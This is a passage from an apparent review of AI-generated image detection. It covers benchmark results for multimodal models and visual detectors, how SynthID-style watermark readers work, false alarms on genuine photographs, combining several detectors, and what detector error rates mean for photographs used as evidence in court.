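When the crop removed neither text nor watermarks, the general-purpose models did about as well as before, which is good evidence that they had been using those clues. Cropping lowered GPT-5.6-sol's recall the most, from 61.9% to 34.1%. It rejected a post about a train because of a visible watermark from the video generator Sora, then accepted the cropped version as plausible news footage.

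The visual detectors probably improved because the fake filled more of the input after cropping. AIDE accounts for almost half of the average gain, and the other nine detectors gained 3.0 points on average. In a separate test, the researchers blurred the surroundings but kept the picture at its original size. PE-518 caught 13 of the 126 fakes in the original files, 16 with blurred surroundings and 18 after cropping. Both the surroundings and the size of the picture may matter, but these differences are small.

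The test cannot show whether captions also cause false alarms, because all 126 pictures are fake. Real photographs often circulate with sensational or false captions too. A model that treats such a caption as evidence that the picture is fake could wrongly flag a real photograph.

### Edits compared with their originals

The benchmark pairs 20 edited photographs with their originals. A system gets a pair right only if it flags the edit and accepts the original. On 17 of the 20 pairs, most systems accepted both pictures, and no system got the shopfront pair right. Gemini-3.8-Flash did best with eight correct pairs, followed by Kimi-K3 with seven. The best visual detector, Dual Data Alignment, got five right, and PE-518 got none.

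A better threshold could help only if a detector scores the edited version higher than the original. The best detectors, three visual ones, each did this on 14 of the 20 pairs. A detector that guessed at random would get 14 or more right about 6% of the time, and ten detectors were tested, so this is weak evidence that any of them responded to the edits. Twenty pairs are also too few to rank the systems reliably.

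*WorldFact-Bench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of 1,274 pairs and uses 1,000 of them for testing. Each edit changes a detail that someone could look up. For example, a film poster might credit an actor who was not in the film. The best model without search access, Gemini-3.5-Flash, got 32.2% of the pairs right. It accepted 95% of the originals but caught only 36% of the edits. The best visual detector, PROBE, got 14.2% of the pairs right.

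The researchers made these edits themselves, so the test is less realistic than one with edits found in circulation. But it suggests that the poor results on edits are not limited to the 20 pairs in WildAIGC-Bench. It also shows that looking up facts can help. With search results, Kimi-K2.6 got 26.9% of pairs right, up from 12.9%, and wrongly flagged fewer originals.

### Event knowledge and prior exposure

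The general-purpose models can compare a picture with general knowledge about the world, whereas visual detectors cannot check a scene against the historical record. One fake shows the Hollywood sign on fire. Kimi-K3 flagged it because the sign did not burn in the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, while GPT-5.6-sol accepted it because the firelight and terrain looked consistent. Gemini-3.8-Flash flagged a picture of a flooded Disney World because the layout did not match the real park.

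These explanations are only weak evidence of how the models reached their verdicts. The models were prompted to give the verdict before the reason, so they may have come up with the reason afterwards. The Kimi and Gemini explanations also mention visual flaws, such as irregular letters or distorted buildings, which alone could have led to the verdict. The cropping test is stronger evidence because it changes the input and measures the effect on the verdict.

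The models' training data may also have included articles about some of these fakes, because fact-checkers had written publicly about many of them. A model that had learned from an article that a particular picture is fake would do well here even if it could not detect a new one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but their results do not show how much it affected the scores. Comparing each model's accuracy on fakes from before and after its training data ends would help to show how much of its performance comes from memorisation.

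Prior exposure cannot explain all the success of general-purpose models. Most of the fakes in RRDataset were new when Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o on them. It was 84.1% accurate, better than 16 of the 17 detectors, most of which had trained on part of the dataset. But other general-purpose models scored as low as 53.6%. GPT-4o also did worse on damaged images, with recall falling from 96.3% on original files to 69.2% on recaptured ones.

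The advantage seems smaller when there is no event to check. On ITW-SM, the general-purpose model Gemma 3 had an AUC of 0.840, while the best visual detector that Konstantinidou and colleagues retrained reached 0.982. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of generated faces, found that six general-purpose models detected an average of 50.4% of faces made with Gemini 3. It also reports large differences between generators.

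In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected more than 150,000 misleading X posts that had received Community Notes. Specialised detectors and multimodal models both became steadily worse at telling AI images from authentic ones as generators improved.

### Where the images come from

WildAIGC-Bench can include only fakes that someone has documented. Like Deepfake-Eval-2024, it probably lacks the most convincing ones. It also lacks fakes that fact-checkers considered too minor to investigate. The fact-checking site Lead Stories supplied 131 of the 600 images. Fakes with a watermark are easier to document, so the benchmark may over-represent generators that add one. For several images, the evidence includes a fact-checker's report of Google's SynthID watermark.

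The 638 authentic photographs are less varied than the fakes. They come from only 89 web pages, compared with 487 for the fakes, and five news sites supplied 565 of them, so most are professional press pictures. A low false-positive rate on such pictures does not guarantee a low rate on phone photographs or on pictures that people have saved and shared many times.

Yu and colleagues also calculated scores in which every web page counts equally, to check the influence of large photo galleries and long articles. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 79.2% to 76.6% but stayed first. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 71.1% to 65.3%, so some models' scores depend noticeably on which pages the images came from. This reweighting cannot make up for kinds of photograph missing from the benchmark.

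## Genuine photographs flagged as AI: Full Fact's check of Google's detector

In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's SynthID detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said the labels were wrong, and Full Fact described the images as apparently real. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

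A denial from the person who posted a picture does not prove it is authentic. The detector may have given a false alarm, or a colleague may have run the photograph through an AI tool without mentioning it. Google's update suggests that the detector was at least partly at fault.

### How a watermark reader works

The classifiers in the earlier cases look for traces that a generator leaves by accident. SynthID, by contrast, is an invisible watermark that Google has deliberately added to the output of its image tools since 2023, according to *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026). Google's detection website opened on 7 October 2026, and anyone can use it to check an image or video. Novak says it covers tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, while Bell (2026), in *Google's AI detection website is now available*, also names Apple.

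A much simpler watermark than SynthID shows the principle. The generator's software adds a secret pattern to the picture, raising some pixel values by a small amount $\alpha$ and lowering the others by the same amount. The pattern $w_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random for each pixel. To check a picture with $N$ pixel values $x_i$ and average value $\bar x$, the reader computes

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(x_i - \bar x).$$

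In an unmarked picture the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, and $s$ typically differs from zero by about $\sigma/\sqrt N$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the pixel values. In a marked picture, $s$ is close to $\alpha$. With 250,000 pixels, $\sigma = 50$ and $\alpha = 1$, the typical variation is 0.1, well below the marked picture's score of about 1. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its area only doubles that variation, provided the reader can still line up the pattern.

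The watermark reader still needs a threshold. In this example, setting it at 0.31 would wrongly flag about 0.1% of unmarked pictures. Google set the same false-positive rate when it evaluated a version of SynthID for partner companies, according to *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026). At that rate, a reader working as designed would wrongly flag about five in every 5,000 unmarked photographs.

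In the simple scheme, these errors have little to do with how a camera processed the photograph, because the secret pattern is random. A classifier lacks this protection because authentic photographs can contain the same traces it has learned to associate with fakes. But a classifier can be used on pictures from any generator, whereas a watermark reader misses every fake without a mark. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell whose watermark survived screenshots and sharing on several platforms. The same check would have missed a similar picture made without a watermark by an open-source model.

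### Results that pass through a chatbot

Google also built the reader into its chatbot Gemini, which sometimes reported the results wrongly. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini repeatedly in January 2026 about a doctored picture the White House had posted of a person crying. Its first answer was that the picture contained markers of Google's AI tools, and its third was that Google's AI had not made the picture.

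In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that the result for the first file in a chat tended to carry over to the second. Gemini missed the watermark in a marked video after checking an unmarked image, and the same fault could make a real picture seem marked when checked after an AI-generated one. Several staff members reproduced the problem with different files. Lead Stories suspected that the problem lay in the connection between the chatbot and the watermark reader, not in the watermark itself. OpenAI offers its watermark reader as a separate tool, which it announced in May 2026, according to Indicator.

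Gemini made a different error in Novak's test. It had generated a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. When Novak asked about the picture, Gemini's response described it as a real photograph of the two men to which someone had added Grimace. The response correctly identified that AI was involved, but a user who believed the explanation would have accepted most of a fake picture as authentic.

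### What counts as manipulated

Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* concerns a photograph of a Scottish National Party press event in which the writing on the signs was garbled. Other photographs of the event show clear writing and a darker billboard. The party did not answer directly when Full Fact asked about AI. It said someone had edited the picture quickly to enhance a billboard obscured by sunlight, and that the people in it were real.

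The garbled writing suggests that software redrew some of the pixels in this photograph, so a flag for AI editing looks correct. The same flag would be misleading if readers took it to mean that the people weren't there. A watermark reader cannot determine whether they were, because a tool that marks its whole output leaves the same mark whether the user brightened a billboard or added a crowd.

Routine image processing often raises the same difficulty. Phones use neural networks to brighten night photographs and remove noise, and upscaling software adds detail that the camera never recorded. JPEG AI, a newer compression standard, uses neural networks to encode a picture and then rebuild it. The decoder in a diffusion model does a similar job to JPEG AI's decoder, and it leaves traces even in an authentic photograph that has only passed through it.

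Some benchmarks include such photographs as fakes, so their results suggest how often detectors would flag them. GSD-CLIP was just over 90% accurate on the enlarged photographs and the brightened night photographs in UniversalFakeDetect. If each set has equal numbers of processed and ordinary photographs, GSD-CLIP must have flagged at least 81% of the processed ones. Someone whose phone had brightened a night photograph would call such a flag a false alarm.

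Learned compression, such as JPEG AI, could cause even more false alarms. The detector SAFE flagged 93% of photographs that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had only encoded and decoded. The rate for JPEG AI could be much lower because it uses different networks. But two of the better detectors described above, Dual Data Alignment and WaveRep, are trained on reconstructed photographs and videos labelled as fake, so they may be especially likely to flag an authentic picture that a neural decoder has rebuilt.

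Older kinds of processing cause false alarms too. The head of ZeroGPT, a company that sells a detector, told NewsGuard in May 2026 that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can make its tool flag real images. He added that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features. Detectors may therefore be less reliable on these pictures, which are among those people most want to check.

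False alarms also give people a reason to dismiss a genuine picture. Legal scholars use the term "liar's dividend" to describe how the existence of convincing fakes lets people plausibly deny authentic evidence. Full Fact's *Row over 'Jimmy Savile' banner images in Makerfield by-election* describes a dispute in which people claimed that an AI-edited version of a photograph was the original. Full Fact found no evidence that the other version was fake, and a councillor shown in it apologised for appearing beside the banner.

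Finding the original is often the best way to settle such a case. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* identifies edited versions of two photographs that the MP Lee Anderson had posted. Comparing them with the originals shows that the edits altered the apparent ethnicity of his supporters and, in one picture, the wording of a sign, changes that neither a watermark nor a classifier's score would show.

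### Do several detectors make the same mistakes?

Without an original, an investigator can try several detectors and see whether they agree. Ali tested this on 2,000 images made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 authentic photographs. The generated images were posted on X between 21 and 28 April 2026, the week of the model's launch, and the photographs were uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014.

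Ali ran OpenAI's watermark reader on 200 pictures of each kind. The reader detected the mark in none of the 145 AI images posted from 21 to 24 April and in 36 of the 55 posted from 25 to 28 April. OpenAI had therefore begun marking its images more than three weeks before it announced this on 19 May. Some of the 19 later images without a detected mark may date from before the change, since Ali knew when people had posted them but not when they had made them. X had removed the C2PA metadata, a signed record of origin that OpenAI attaches to its files.

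Google's detector flagged none of the 200 authentic photographs as AI. With so few photographs, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate extends to 1.83%, so the result is consistent with the 0.1% rate in Google's evaluation, but also with a rate ten times as high.

Ali ran three openly available classifiers on all 4,000 pictures. The first two both use the image encoder SigLIP 2, and the second combines it with DINOv2:

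| Detector or rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 85.0% | 16.8% |
| SigLIP 2 with DINOv2 | 79.1% | 5.5% |
| Community Forensics | 7.5% | 0.05% |
| At least one of the three | 95.7% | 20.7% |
| At least two of the three | 69.5% | 1.7% |
| All three | 6.5% | 0% |

Community Forensics did badly mainly because its threshold was too high. A much lower threshold would have separated the two groups.

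Ali used the $\phi$ coefficient to measure how much the detectors overlapped. It is 1 if two detectors catch exactly the same fakes and 0 if their detections are unrelated. No pair scored above 0.35, which is encouraging for recall because one detector often catches fakes that another misses. But a rule that requires two detectors to agree also depends on whether they raise false alarms on the same authentic photographs, which this measure does not cover.

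The counts of false alarms help here. The two SigLIP 2 classifiers wrongly flagged 336 and 110 of the 2,000 photographs. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about

$$\frac{336 \times 110}{2000} \approx 18$$

of them. In fact 33 photographs received two false alarms, almost all from this pair. The shared encoder may be part of the reason. In the smaller sample of 200 photographs, four received two false alarms, which is what independence would predict, so the size of the overlap is uncertain.

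On that smaller sample, Ali also included the watermark reader and Hive's commercial classifier. Requiring at least two of the five detectors to flag an image gave a recall of 91.5% and a false-positive rate of 2.0%. Hive alone caught 84.0% of the fakes and flagged no authentic photographs. The two-detector rule was more accurate overall, at 94.8% compared with 92.0%, but Hive alone would have better suited an investigator who mainly wanted to avoid false alarms. Hive was probably built to recognise this generator's images, since it named GPT-Image-2 as the most likely source of 117 of the 168 fakes it caught. Ali did not compare the two-detector rule with a stricter threshold on a single detector, which also reduces false alarms but lowers recall.

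None of the photographs is newer than 2014, so these false-positive rates may not hold for pictures from current phones.

### Photographs as evidence in court

The study closest to courtroom use is by McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues, in *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence*. Their corpus has 1,505 items, of which 720 are authentic. The authentic material consists of surveillance frames, dashcam stills and consumer photographs from existing public datasets. The researchers took surveillance frames from two datasets, so that a detector could not treat the look of a single one as a sign of authenticity. The other 785 items are manipulated or invented:

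| What the generator changed | Images | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scene conditions | 349 | Weather, lighting, time of day, number of people |
| One important element | 301 | A removed person, a different traffic-light colour, added damage |
| Everything | 135 | A complete picture made from a written prompt |

A vision model tagged possible source frames with details such as the weather, signs and visible damage, so that each requested edit suited its scene. No source frame appears twice. The researchers wrote 27 prompt templates that imitate a person without special skills asking for only one change. They ran the prompts through GPT Image 2, Gemini 3.1 with Nano Banana 2, and Adobe's Firefly 5. A smaller group of images also went through several rounds of manual refinement.

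McConvey and colleagues tested four released detectors at their usual thresholds, without retraining. UFD is the linear classifier on fixed CLIP features, and CNNSpot is the network trained on ProGAN. The last column, recall divided by the false-positive rate, follows from their figures:

| Detector | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 0.674 | 46.9% | 22.4% | 2.1 |
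| UFD | 0.643 | 33.6% | 16.8% | 2.0 |
| DRCT | 0.621 | 23.8% | 14.1% | 1.7 |
| CNNSpot | 0.639 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.0 |

D3's AUC was 0.78 on consumer photographs, 0.69 on surveillance frames and 0.55 on dashcam stills, so an average error rate would mislead a court assessing a dashcam picture. The consumer photographs come from CASIA v2.0, a 2013 dataset, so the corpus does not test recent phone processing.

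The researchers argue that wrongly discrediting genuine evidence is the worse error in court. Accuracy hides this because it gives both kinds of error the same weight. The ratio in the last column is more useful, because it shows how much a flag should change the odds that a picture is manipulated:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}}.$$

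Suppose the other evidence gives a 10% chance that an exhibit is manipulated. A flag from D3 raises that chance to about 19%, and the absence of a flag lowers it only to about 7%, so neither result would help a court much.

A second detector adds less evidence if it makes similar mistakes to the first. Ali compares agreement between detectors to a principle of Scottish criminal law, which requires evidence for crucial facts from a second, independent source. In Ali's data, the two SigLIP 2 classifiers have ratios of 5.1 and 14.4. If the classifiers were independent, their combined ratio would be the product, about 73. The measured ratio when both flagged a picture was about 42, because their false alarms overlapped.

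A court would therefore need to know the false-positive rate for the exact combination of detectors and thresholds in use, measured on authentic pictures like the exhibit, and how many pictures were tested. Even a detector that flagged none of the 720 authentic items in this corpus could have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 authentic pictures with no false positives.
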